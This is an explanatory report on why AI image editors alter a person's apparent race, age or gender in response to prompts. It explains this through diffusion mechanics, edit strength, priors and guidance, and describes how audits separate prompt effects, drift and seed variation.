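# Why AI image tools change a person's apparent race, age or gender when only the prompt changes, and how audits detect it

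## The problem, and how image generators work

AI image editors take a photograph and a written instruction and return an edited photograph. People use them to tidy a background, try out a haircut or turn a snapshot into a portrait for a job application. Sometimes the person in the edited photograph also looks lighter-skinned, younger or of another gender, although the instruction mentioned none of these. Researchers audit these tools to find out how often this happens, to whom, and whether the wording of the instruction causes it. In this report, the *source portrait* is the original photograph, the *edit prompt* is the instruction, and an *unrequested change* is a change in apparent race, age or gender that the prompt did not ask for.

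### The Rona Wang case

The best-known example dates from 14 July 2023, when Rona Wang, a 24-year-old recent graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uploaded a selfie to the image tool Playground AI to get a picture for LinkedIn. Business Insider's *An Asian MIT student asked AI to turn an image of her* (2023) quotes her prompt as "Give the girl from the original photo a professional linkedin profile photo." The news site JOE (2023) noted that the tool kept the background and her MIT sweatshirt but turned her brown eyes blue and made her skin lighter and freckled. Wang adds in *Colorless* (2024), a short story with a factual introduction, that it also lightened her hair and changed the shape of her nose, so that she, an Asian woman, appeared white.

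The tool changed almost nothing except Wang's face, adding no blazer or office, so it was tempting to read the new face as the tool's rendering of the word "professional". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the case in its AI incident monitor as *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias* (2023). The entry's machine-written summary treats the single output as a demonstration of racial bias. Wang was more careful, telling a reporter for The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more 'professional.'* (2023) that she did not want to jump to the conclusion that the AI was racist.

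Suhail Doshi, the founder and chief executive of Playground AI, declined the Globe's request for an interview. In response to its questions, he asked whether rolling a die once and getting a 1 would mean that he would always get a 1, or that the die "was trained to be predisposed to rolling a 1".

The reply is right that one output cannot show what a tool tends to do. The obvious response is to repeat the edit, as Dan Luu did in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, using photos of himself. But a photo editor should return the person in the photo, so if Playground AI really was drawing a face at random, as the comparison to a die implies, it had already failed at the job Wang gave it. The reply leaves open which kind of failure this was.

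### Three explanations of one changed face

In the Globe's report, Wang and Doshi raised three possible explanations. Wang suggested that the tool might have learned from photos in which most people in "professional" scenes were white. That would be a *prompt effect*, a change that depends on the prompt. A request for a different background, for example, would have left her looking Asian. Doshi wrote that the tool "definitely can't preserve identity of a face". If a tool loses part of a face and tends to change it in the same way every time, the result is *general drift*, which appears whatever the prompt says. Wang also allowed that her picture might have been a blip, and Doshi made the same point when he compared it to a die roll. Image generators start from random noise, which is set by a number called the *seed*. Differences between outputs from the same portrait and prompt under different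 seeds are *seed variation*.

All of these can be present in a single image. Take some invented numbers. An editor lightens skin by 4 points on some brightness scale whenever it redraws a face, and the words "professional headshot" add another 2 points on average. Individual runs scatter by up to 5 points either way. One run with the professional prompt could then come back anywhere from 1 to 11 points lighter. An output 9 points lighter would look like strong evidence about the word "professional", when the word contributed 2 points, the drift 4 and the seed the remaining 3. (Real changes need not add up so neatly. A prompt might pull hardest on exactly those faces that the drift has already blurred.)

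Only the prompt effect is prompt-driven stereotyping. Drift is still harmful, because a person whose skin gets lighter under every prompt loses just as much of their likeness, and drift can affect some groups more than others. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) found lighter skin in 62–71% of the portraits produced by three recent image editors. This happened with prompts about occupations and with prompts about subjects such as disability and ageing, so it looks more like drift than a stereotype about any one job. But all of the prompts had some social content, so the audit has no neutral edit for comparison.

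AI image editors make unrequested changes even when the prompt has no social content. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six editors instructions about hair, glasses, hats and head direction, and evaluated about a million images. The editors made an average of 25 extra changes per 100 instructions. Several changed a person's hair colour when the instruction was only about hairstyle. The average covers changes to hair, beards, accessories and pose, not apparent race or gender. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an innocent prompt changes only the requested feature, and has to measure a baseline with a *control edit*, such as a new background.

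### Why a source portrait helps the auditor

Image tools can also work from text alone. A user types "a photo of a lawyer" and gets a picture of an invented person. Many audits study this kind of generation, but they have no original image of the person to compare with the output.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) covers 3,200 images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced from neutral prompts, one of which used the word "someone". A classifier labelled 61.5% of the people as women, but the two systems leaned in opposite directions, so the pooled figure describes neither of them well. Because the prompts were neutral, the gender of any one person in the images can't be called a mistake. Any fault lies in the proportions, and to identify it an auditor needs a view on what the proportions should have been.

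*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of occupational prompts, found that 59.1% of 8,000 images from four open-source generators showed people who looked white. Whether that is too many depends on what it is compared with: equal shares, the world's population, or the American workforce in each occupation. The paper leaves the comparison with American labour statistics on race to later work. Even matching such statistics would not satisfy everyone. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Job, New Gender?* that a generator which reproduces the real share of men among lawyers may be reproducing unequal access to education and jobs.

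Editing avoids most of this argument. BiasPainter, the audit method that Wang and colleagues built, asks a generator to edit photographs of people using prompts that could apply to anyone. If an edit makes a woman a lawyer, she should still look like a woman, whatever share of lawyers are women. Apparent race, age and gender should not change at all, so the auditor can compare each output with the original portrait. In the notation of Seo and colleagues, an editor $M$ takes a source portrait $i$ and a prompt $p$ and returns $M(i, p)$, which the auditor checks against both $i$ and $p$.

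Some changes are correct, such as an older face when the prompt asks for one. Comparing the output with the source portrait shows that something changed, but not why, because a prompt effect, general drift and an unlucky seed can all produce the same pair of pictures. Knowing how the generator makes a picture helps explain where each of these comes from.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

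Many image generators and editors are *diffusion models* or closely related models. Developers train a neural network to remove noise from pictures, then give it pure noise, which it turns into a new picture.

Training starts with a real image, which the training program mixes with random noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

$$x_i = \bar{\alpha}_i\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i^2}\;\epsilon$$

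where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $i$ is the noise level. The factor $\bar{\alpha}_i$ shrinks as $i$ goes up, so the picture fades and the noise takes over. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and has to predict $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise, over a large collection of images and every level of noise. Lai and colleagues compare the result to a "noise detective".

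Generation runs the other way, starting with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates how much of the image is noise and how much is picture, and the program moves slightly towards the picture. The original method needed about 1,000 of these *denoising steps*, and later methods need far fewer. Early steps set the overall structure and later steps add fine detail.

A heavily noisy image could have come from many different clean ones, and the prediction that minimises squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is given the training data. So where the noise leaves details of a face unclear, the network's estimate tends towards what was common in its training images.

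Most current systems denoise a compressed version of the image, called the *latent*, because denoising pixels directly is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network, an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and whose decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Noising and denoising both happen in the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. According to *Latent Fusion* (2026), the encoder of FLUX.2 Klein, a recent model, shrinks the image eightfold in each direction, and the model then groups the result into blocks that each stand for 16 by 16 pixels. Each block replaces 768 colour values with 128 numbers, and a face 160 pixels wide is ten blocks across.

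The seed sets the random noise from which a generator starts, and this noise affects the finished picture. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested 1,024 seeds on two generators with more than 22,000 prompts, producing about 46 million images. A classifier given only a finished picture could identify its seed with over 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or pictures with a border, whatever the prompt. Switching to another seed partway through the denoising did not visibly change the picture, so the seed's influence comes from the noise at the very start. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that similar prompts give pictures with similar poses and colours when they start from the same noise. Both papers study generation from text. When a tool edits a portrait, the portrait determines much of the result and presumably reduces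 the seed's influence, but an auditor has to measure by how much for each editor.

**Text.** The prompt enters at every denoising step. A text encoder turns the words into lists of numbers, and the image network draws on them through a mechanism called *cross-attention*, which Rombach and colleagues write as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each region of the latent gets a score for how well it matches each piece of the prompt, then takes in a mixture of the text's information weighted by those scores. The network learns how to assign these scores from captioned pictures. The formula doesn't confine "professional" to the clothes, so if the word was associated with certain faces in the training data, it can affect the face too. Another setting, *guidance*,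 makes the generator follow its prompt more strongly.

**Editing.** An image editor of the current type is a generator with one more input, the source image. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained one network that edits when it receives a source image and generates from scratch when it does not. It uses *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from the clean image to the noise. When editing, the network receives the source image's latent, with no noise added, as a reference alongside the noisy latent. *Paint-Anything* (2026) uses the same method to recolour objects, and there too the attached latent is the only difference between editing and generating.

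Such an editor therefore redraws the whole image from noise, including the parts nobody wanted to change, unlike a person retouching a photograph with a brush. A face comes back unaltered only if the network redraws it successfully. Batifol and colleagues call keeping a character's appearance accurate over several edits an open problem. They also note that some rival editors, inside large multimodal systems, are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. These systems normally involve random choices too, so the same explanations apply to them.

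Seed variation comes from the starting noise, and prompt effects come from the text. General drift comes from what stays the same in every run: the compression and the network, which was shaped by its training images.

### Why audits say "apparent"

Playground AI changed what a viewer would take Rona Wang's race to be from the picture, and that is all an audit of images can measure. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) refers to "perceived" race and gender, *Newer Is Not Fairer* to "white presentation", and Seo and colleagues to "White-presenting" appearances. Here, *apparent race, age or gender* likewise means what a person or a classifier reads from an image, rather than the person's actual race, age or gender.

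Judging a real person's race, age or gender from a photograph can give the wrong answer even before the image is edited. A person invented by a generator has only an apparent race, age and gender. Judging from an image also forces choices that people describing themselves would not have to make. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a broad spectrum of genders but score only male and female, because they see no accurate way to place someone on that spectrum by looks. They also consider race hard to tell from a photograph, so they look for a marked change in skin tone instead, which would miss a reshaped nose or a new eye colour. Seo and colleagues had two AI models score each edited portrait, and they treat the scores as signals about groups of images, not as labels for the individuals in them.

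## How an editor loses parts of a face and fills them in

Current editors start from pure noise and use the source portrait as a reference. An older method is easier to follow because it erases part of the portrait, with the user choosing how much, and then generates a replacement.

### Adding noise and taking it away again

The method comes from *SDEdit*, by Meng, He and colleagues (2021). A diffusion model normally starts at the highest noise level, $t=1$, and works down to a clean picture at $t=0$. In SDEdit it starts somewhere in between. The program takes the user's picture $x$, picks a level $t_0$ and adds noise:

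$$x(t_0) = x + \sigma(t_0)\,z$$

Here $z$ is random noise and $\sigma(t_0)$ sets how much is added. The editor then runs the ordinary denoising steps from $t_0$ down to zero. This takes no extra training, because a half-noised photograph is much like what the network receives halfway through generating a picture from scratch.

The original method did not use a prompt. Users painted rough coloured strokes, and the network turned them into something like a photograph. A version of the method for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, also takes a prompt. In that version, $t_0$ is called *strength*, or edit strength. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) compares this version with its own editor.

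At a strength of 0.2, for example, most of the portrait is still visible through the noise. Any clean picture that matches what is visible will look much like the original, so the prompt can change little. At 0.8, the noise hides nearly everything except the broad arrangement of light and dark. Many different faces could match that arrangement, and the prompt largely determines which kind of face the editor produces. At 1, the portrait is completely lost, and the editor produces a new picture of whatever the prompt describes.

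Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off on rough paintings of scenes. As $t_0$ rose, the outputs became more realistic but moved further from the painting, and values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well. They also proved an upper limit on how far an output is likely to stray from the original, and the limit rises with the noise. Both results use distance in pixels, which is a poor measure of how much a person has changed, because a new jacket alters far more pixels than a different eye shape does.

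The bigger problem for headshots is that the noise covers the whole picture equally. Turning a sweatshirt into a blazer takes a high strength, which adds just as much noise to the face. Meng and colleagues describe a variant in which the user masks the regions to keep. A mask over the face would protect it, but someone who only types "a professional headshot" doesn't draw one.

### Refilling a face is a guess from evidence

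Once the program has added the noise, many clean faces could lie underneath it. An ideal generator picks one of them at random. The chance of each face depends on how well it fits the noised portrait and on how common such faces are among pictures for that prompt. This is Bayes' rule. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possibilities, the person's original apparent race $O$ and another one $N$. Then

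$$\frac{P(O \mid y, p)}{P(N \mid y, p)} = \frac{P(y \mid O)}{P(y \mid N)} \times \frac{P(O \mid p)}{P(N \mid p)}$$

where $y$ is the noised portrait and $p$ is the prompt. The first ratio on the right is the evidence that the noise has left in the portrait. The second is the prompt's *prior*: the mix of faces the generator would produce from the prompt alone, which it learned from captioned pictures.

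Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence in the noised portrait favours the original race 3 to 1. If the prompt's prior is even, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the editor keeps the original race in 75% of edits. If a different prompt has a prior of 9 to 1 against that race, the odds become 3 to 9 and the editor keeps it in only 25% of edits, although the portrait and the noise are the same. With less noise, the evidence might be 81 to 1. The odds with the second prompt would then be 81 to 9, and the editor would keep the original race in 90% of edits.

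| Evidence left in the portrait | Survival with an even prior | Survival with a prior 9 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (more noise) | 75% | 25% |
| 81 to 1 (less noise) | 99% | 90% |

Halving the noise is enough to raise the evidence ratio from 3 to 81. For two particular faces a distance $D$ apart, the logarithm of the ratio averages $D^2/2\sigma^2$, so halving the noise $\sigma$ multiplies that average by four, and $3^4$ is 81. A moderate cut in the noise can therefore protect a face very well. The ratio also varies from one random draw to another. At the higher noise level, about 23% of draws would produce a noised portrait that favoured the wrong face, which is one way a new seed can change the result.

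Suppose a control edit, such as a new background, has the even prior and "a professional headshot" has the lopsided one. At the higher noise level, the apparent race changes in 25% of control edits and 75% of headshot edits, a prompt effect of 50 percentage points. At the lower level, the figures are about 1% and 10%, and the prompt effect is only 9 points. The generator's associations are the same at both noise levels, so an audit's measure of how strongly a tool stereotypes partly reflects how much of the original portrait the tool discards.

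Edits also change some people's apparent race more often than others'. If the headshot prompt alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a person's race, the same weak evidence raises the odds to 27 to 1, and the apparent race survives in 96% of edits. Both people's faces lost the same amount of detail, but the generator's default matched only this person's race.

Real generators sample only approximately, and race isn't binary, so the example helps explain how editors behave but doesn't predict any particular tool's error rate. Researchers have measured the same pattern in a related problem, where blur removes the detail instead of noise.

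### What happened with blurred faces

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian et al., 2020) presents a program that sharpens very small pictures of faces. The program searches the outputs of StyleGAN, a face generator, for a sharp face that matches the blurry input when shrunk. Many faces can match the same input, so from one blurred picture Menon and colleagues were able to produce several portraits of visibly different people, any of whom could have been the original.

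The program became notorious when it turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a white man. To check whether the search failed more often for some groups, Menon and colleagues ran it on 100 faces from each subgroup of a more balanced dataset. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, and they judged these gaps too small to be the main cause. Widening the search and restarting it from new random points made no apparent difference. They concluded that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than others, and cited an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of its pictures showed white people and 10.1% Black people. Because the blurred picture gave only weak evidence of what the person looked like, StyleGAN's prior determined the missing details.

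The result depends on how a program chooses among the possibilities, as well as on a skewed prior. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a blurred picture never favours a cat by more than 2 to 1. Then a dog is always the likelier answer, with a probability of at least two thirds. A program that always returns the likeliest answer will never return a cat. A program that uses *posterior sampling*, picking at random according to the probabilities, will return a cat in a third of the cases where the evidence favours one by 2 to 1.

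When PULSE reconstructed pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels using a generator trained on 80% dogs, it turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. With a generator retrained on 80% cats, the errors reversed, and PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats but only 1 of 500 cats into a dog. This rules out the explanation that cats are simply harder to reconstruct.

Posterior sampling split its errors much more evenly between the species, getting 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong with the dog-heavy generator. But there were four times as many dogs, so 56% of the cats were reconstructed as the wrong species, compared with only 12% of the dogs. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove that better sampling can't avoid it. When one group is a majority and the blurred pictures don't always distinguish it from the others, no method can both preserve every group at the same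 rate and keep the overall mix of the outputs equal to that of the inputs.

Reweighting the generator can equalise the survival rates, but somebody has to choose the groups. Jalal and colleagues show that when pictures are ambiguous, a method that equalises the rates for white and Asian people can't also equalise them for white, South Asian and East Asian people. They take this as a reason to prefer posterior sampling, which does not depend on racial categories.

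A portrait editor is more like posterior sampling than PULSE, since each run involves random noise. It will therefore probably make more errors on faces that are rare for the prompt, even if it samples perfectly. The fairness question is simpler for an editor than for upscaling, where the original face is missing and somebody has to decide how to distribute the wrong guesses. An editor's user supplies a sharp photograph, so if the tool has to guess the person's race, that is because of how it works.

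### When gender and age settle

The Bayesian account leaves out how much noise it takes to lose a particular attribute, and the loss can be sudden. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, generated 200 pictures of laboratory technicians with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then added noise to each and denoised it, much as SDEdit does. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to check whether the technician's apparent gender had stayed the same. It had in over 80% of cases after 80 steps of noise, but in only roughly half after 84 steps.

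For an evenly mixed group, chance alone would produce a match half the time, so the original gender was almost entirely lost within four steps. An overall match rate like this can mislead when the prior is lopsided. If a prompt gave 90% men, replacing every picture with a newly generated one would still produce a match 82% of the time, because most men would be replaced by other men. Only 10% of the women would still look like women.

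Li and Chen explain mathematically why the change is so sudden. They treat the training pictures as clusters that blur into each other as noise increases, starting with the nearest ones. An attribute survives until the noise makes its clusters overlap. The reverse happens during generation, so the attributes that divide pictures most sharply settle first. In a test with 250 pictures of cars, the car's size and the background settled before the car's colour.

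The theorems assume clearly separate clusters, but Li and Chen note that some features, such as colour, vary continuously. Skin tone does too, so it would probably shift gradually as the strength increases, whereas apparent gender flips, but their experiments do not test this.

Finer features settle later. In *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025), Wang, Gao and colleagues altered partly generated images in a model that produces celebrity faces. Changes at 50–60% of the full noise level affected gender and age, while changes at 30–40% affected make-up and face shape. They show this with example pictures but give no counts. If this holds for edited photographs, an edit at medium strength could preserve a person's apparent gender but still change the features from which viewers judge race.

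Newer generators also settle the main attributes early. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, measured how far each denoising step moved a picture towards or away from a given attribute. In one FLUX.1 example, with the prompt "A photo of an Iranian person", the person's age and beard took shape in the first three steps and gender at the seventh. Hardly anything changed after step 20. They also calculated the picture the first step was heading towards, and in three samples it showed a person with a beard and a turban, even where the finished picture had neither. That first estimate is close to the model's prior, because the model has only noise and the prompt to work from at that point.

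In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) intervened in the generation process instead of only observing where attributes appear. They gave four generators a prompt for a man at work, switched to the same prompt for a woman partway through (or the other way round), and counted how often the second gender appeared in the finished picture.

| Generator | Steps until 80% of the man–woman difference in layout had formed | Steps until gender was recognisable in 90% of pictures | Steps before the switch | Pictures showing the second gender |
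|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 12% | 26% | 20 of 50 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 11% | 21% | 10 of 28 | 81% |
| FLUX.1 | 11% | 11% | 6 of 28 | 50% |
| PixArt-Σ | 25% | 35% | 8 of 20 | 100% |

After six steps under the first prompt, FLUX.1 failed to switch gender half the time when the new prompt explicitly asked for it, even with 22 steps left to run. PixArt-Σ, where gender forms later, always switched. Findings about one generator may therefore not apply to another.

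This helps moderate SDEdit edits, which skip the early steps and take the result of those steps from the portrait. If a noised photograph behaves like a half-finished picture, apparent gender should often survive quite high strengths. It may survive slightly less well than the table suggests, because Li and Chen expect freshly added noise to erase an attribute a little sooner than rerunning the remaining steps would.

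It is less clear when age is settled. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the generators drew women younger than men, and tried to reduce such differences by making the early steps follow an average of the two prompts. The age gap shrank by only 29–40%, so much of it must form later. That seems to conflict with Dehdashtian and colleagues' example, where age settled within three steps. Perhaps the early steps fix whether a person looks broadly old or young, and later ones add or remove a few years through skin texture and wrinkles. If so, even a gentle edit could make someone look somewhat younger.

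The settings of the denoising process also affect the output. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on images of handwritten digits, most of which had a background colour specific to the digit. They then injected extra noise at different stages of generation. The extra noise changed how often a digit got its usual colour only when they added it at noise levels between about 5 and 40, on a scale that ran up to 80. As the noise level fell during generation, the colour began to settle at about 40 and was fixed by about 5.

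They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of denoising steps. The share of lawyers who looked male ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. The image quality score soon levelled off, but the share who looked male kept rising. Two auditors who used different numbers of steps could therefore get equally good pictures from the same generator and prompt, yet disagree about its bias.

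All of these experiments used generated pictures and mostly tracked gender, age, clothing or colour, so applying their findings to the apparent race of a person in a real photograph is an inference.

### How current editors take in the portrait

SDEdit has to destroy part of the portrait to edit it. Current editors avoid this by supplying the portrait separately. According to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), InstructPix2Pix, which Brooks and colleagues built on Stable Diffusion, was the first model to learn edits from human instructions.

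InstructPix2Pix starts from a fully noisy latent. At every denoising step the network also receives the latent of the source portrait, with no noise in it, stacked on top of the noisy one. Training minimises

$$\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, \mathcal{E}(c_I),\, c_T\big)\right\rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the edited picture, $\mathcal{E}(c_I)$ is the latent of the source picture, $c_T$ is the instruction and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the network has to predict. Brooks and colleagues set the new connections for the source picture to zero at the start. The network therefore began by ignoring the source, and everything it does to preserve a face it had to learn from examples.

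Those examples were artificial. No large collection of photographs with instructions and correct edits existed, so Brooks and colleagues made one:

1. They wrote instructions and new captions by hand for 700 existing image captions. For "girl with horse at sunset", one instruction was "change the background to a city".
2. They trained the language model GPT-3 on these and had it write many more, which gave 454,445 examples after filtering.
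3. Stable Diffusion drew a "before" and an "after" picture from each pair of captions. Left to itself it tends to draw two unrelated scenes, so they used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which makes the two pictures share part of their attention patterns.
4. They drew 100 candidate pairs for each pair of captions, with different amounts of sharing, and kept those in which the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions, according to CLIP.

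The last step tests whether the right thing changed, without directly testing whether the person stayed the same. If the "after" pictures for a certain kind of instruction tended to show lighter or younger faces, the network would learn to make those changes as part of the edit. A stereotype could plausibly pass from a generator into an editor this way, but Brooks and colleagues did not check their pairs for it.

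InstructPix2Pix receives the portrait as a separate input, but there is still a trade-off between a strong edit and a faithful picture. It has one setting for how closely the output follows the source and another for how closely it follows the instruction. When Brooks and colleagues raised the source setting, the output looked more like the source but matched the requested edit less well. Lowering the strength in SDEdit has the same effect.

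More recent editors work in much the same way. FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, takes the portrait as a clean latent alongside the noisy one, as its predecessor FLUX.1 Kontext did. Qwen-Image-Edit, from Alibaba, takes the portrait as a latent, which carries its appearance, and also processes it together with the instruction in a *vision-language model*, a language model that also accepts images. Step1X-Edit, from the Chinese company StepFun, uses a similar combination. The vision-language model helps with instructions such as "remove the man on the left", which can't be interpreted without the picture.

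### Where facial detail can still go missing

The audits described earlier show that these editors change faces even though they receive the portrait without added noise. In principle, that copy gives them nearly all the evidence they need, and in the Bayesian example the odds in favour of the original face should be enormous. The evidence could weaken in a few places.

Compression is the easiest to examine. FLUX.2 Klein uses 16-pixel blocks, so an eye 20 pixels wide spans only two or three of them. An auditor with access to the model can measure this loss by encoding a portrait and immediately decoding it, with no prompt or denoising. Any change in the face must then come from compression, and counts as general drift.

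The vision-language model may also cause errors, though this is more speculative. Such models learn largely by connecting pictures with text, so their internal summary of a portrait may capture "a young woman in a grey sweatshirt" more reliably than the exact shape of her nose. In an editor with both routes, the latent could supply the missing detail. How much each route contributes to a face is an open question, and the answer may depend on the instruction. A new pose or camera angle makes it harder to copy directly from the latent, so the network has to redraw the face from a more general representation of the person.

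Even a perfect copy of the portrait only helps if the network uses it. The network learned from training pairs how much of a source picture to keep, but the prompt "a professional headshot" doesn't make clear how much that should be. It implies new clothes, lighting and background, and perhaps smoother skin. If similar training pairs also had altered faces, the network may alter the face too. In the Bayesian example, this would act like extra noise, because the output would give too little weight to the evidence from the portrait and more to the prompt's prior.

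The early steps could matter in a current editor because it runs all of them, starting from noise that contains nothing of the person, whereas a moderate SDEdit edit skips them. Whatever is determined about gender or age in those steps has to come from the attached portrait and the prompt. If the prompt outweighs the portrait at that stage, the switching experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that later steps would often fail to correct the error. But that experiment had no attached portrait, which might correct the error at every later step, so the experiment would need to be repeated on an editor.

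Small losses add up when a user edits the same picture repeatedly, because each output becomes the next source portrait. A feature with a 90% chance of surviving one edit has a 59% chance of surviving five in a row. Once a feature changes, the editor no longer has the original to compare with, so even an accurate edit preserves the altered face.

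## How words in a prompt carry race, age and gender

In the Bayesian example, the prior odds for the prompt "a professional headshot" were 9 to 1 against the person's apparent race. In an image generator, such odds come from captioned photographs, through the text encoder and the image network, and not from a number a developer enters. Guidance then makes the odds more lopsided.

### From captions to faces

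A photograph of an executive shows a person with an apparent race, age and gender, even though the definition of "executive" includes none of these. If most captioned photographs of executives show middle-aged white men, a network that learns to connect captions with pictures will connect the word with such men, even if no caption describes their looks.

Many generators, including the early versions of Stable Diffusion, take their text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and its training moved each caption's embedding closer to its own picture's. The embedding of "executive" therefore reflects whatever the pictures of executives had in common, including facial features as well as suits.

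Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether a word like "doctor" carries race or gender, because pictures of male and female doctors may also differ in clothes, lighting and background. In *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by generating sets of nearly identical pictures that differed only in apparent race and gender. They then searched these pictures with neutral captions. For "doctor", CLIP's 12 best matches included women of most races, but the only men were white. A similar model, SLIP, strongly favoured white men, and another, ALIP, favoured Indian and Middle Eastern men. Twelve pictures are too few to establish proportions, but the results suggest that the same word can have different associations in different encoders.

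Prompts that mention no gender also tend to be closer to their masculine versions than to their feminine ones. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) reports this for three versions of Stable Diffusion, which use two different text encoders between them.

*LightFair* (2025) compares how close the encoder's embeddings of 80 occupations are to typical pictures of men and of women. "CEO" is closer to the men and "nurse" to the women. Occupations with more lopsided distances also had a more lopsided gender split in 500 generated pictures of each. Retraining only the encoder, to even out the distances, made the pictures more balanced. This is better evidence that the encoder contributes to the skew than the correlation alone, which could reflect a common cause in the training data.

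The image network also learns its own associations from what was common in its training pictures. If most pictures captioned "executive" showed men, it tends towards a man's face for that word. For six occupations, *LightFair* found a larger gender skew in the finished pictures than in the text embeddings, which suggests that the image network amplifies the skew it receives. The comparison is rough, though, because text distances and picture distances are not strictly on the same scale.

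Words other than job titles also carry such associations. When Dehdashtian and colleagues asked FLUX.1 for an Iranian person, 66.5% of the pictures showed someone who looked old and 83.6% showed a man; they put the real shares at 40% and 50%. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five generators 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings. In about 2.3 million usable pictures, women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with people, and men in technical or physical work. If an auditor's control edit moves someone to a kitchen or a workshop, the new setting could itself affect the person's apparent gender, so a plain grey wall is probably safer.

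### How guidance strengthens an association

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans devised *classifier-free guidance*, the usual form of guidance. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with a blank prompt $\varnothing$. The program combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

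When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, the blank predictions cancel out and the network uses only the prompt. At higher values, the program exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The pictures usually get sharper and match the prompt better, but they become less varied. The difference in the brackets contains everything the network associates with "executive", and the program can't separate the suit from the face, so it multiplies both. It also uses the same text embedding at every step, so any bias in the embedding acts each time, as *FAIRT2V* (2026) points out for video generators.

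There is an idealised way to read the formula. The difference between the two predictions points towards pictures that the prompt would fit better. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) describes this as an implicit classifier: a network that can draw pictures for a caption can also, by Bayes' rule, rate how likely the caption is for a given picture. On this reading, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, also set out, the generator aims to draw each picture $x$ with a probability proportional to

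$$p(x)\; p(c \mid x)^{s}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely the picture is without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how likely the prompt is as the picture's caption. Guidance raises $p(c \mid x)$ to the power $s$.

Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt, and a man's picture is three times as likely as a woman's to have the caption "executive". With $s = 1$, the odds that an executive is drawn as a man are 3 to 1, so a quarter of the executives are women. With the same training data and $s = 4$, the odds are $3^4$, or 81 to 1, and about one executive in 80 is a woman. At $s = 7.5$, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the odds would be about 3,800 to 1.

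Real generators follow this only roughly. One reason is that 3 to 1 is an average. Some pictures of women, perhaps those in suits and boardrooms, fit "executive" very well, and guidance favours them over many pictures of men. The other reason is that the formula would give the stated probabilities if the program could apply the power to finished pictures, but the program works on noisy ones. Noise blurs the probabilities, and blurring them before raising them to a power gives a different result from blurring them afterwards. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance does not produce the intended distribution. They also showed that a large enough scale pushes the output away from realistic pictures, because a network's predictions always contain some error.

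In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed guidance in a simplified model that they could solve exactly. They found that guidance exaggerates the features that set the prompted pictures apart. It also gathers the outputs, up to a limit, around the single picture the generator would draw if its starting noise were all zeros. Both effects also appeared in large image generators. For portraits, this would mean faces that look more stereotypical and more alike.

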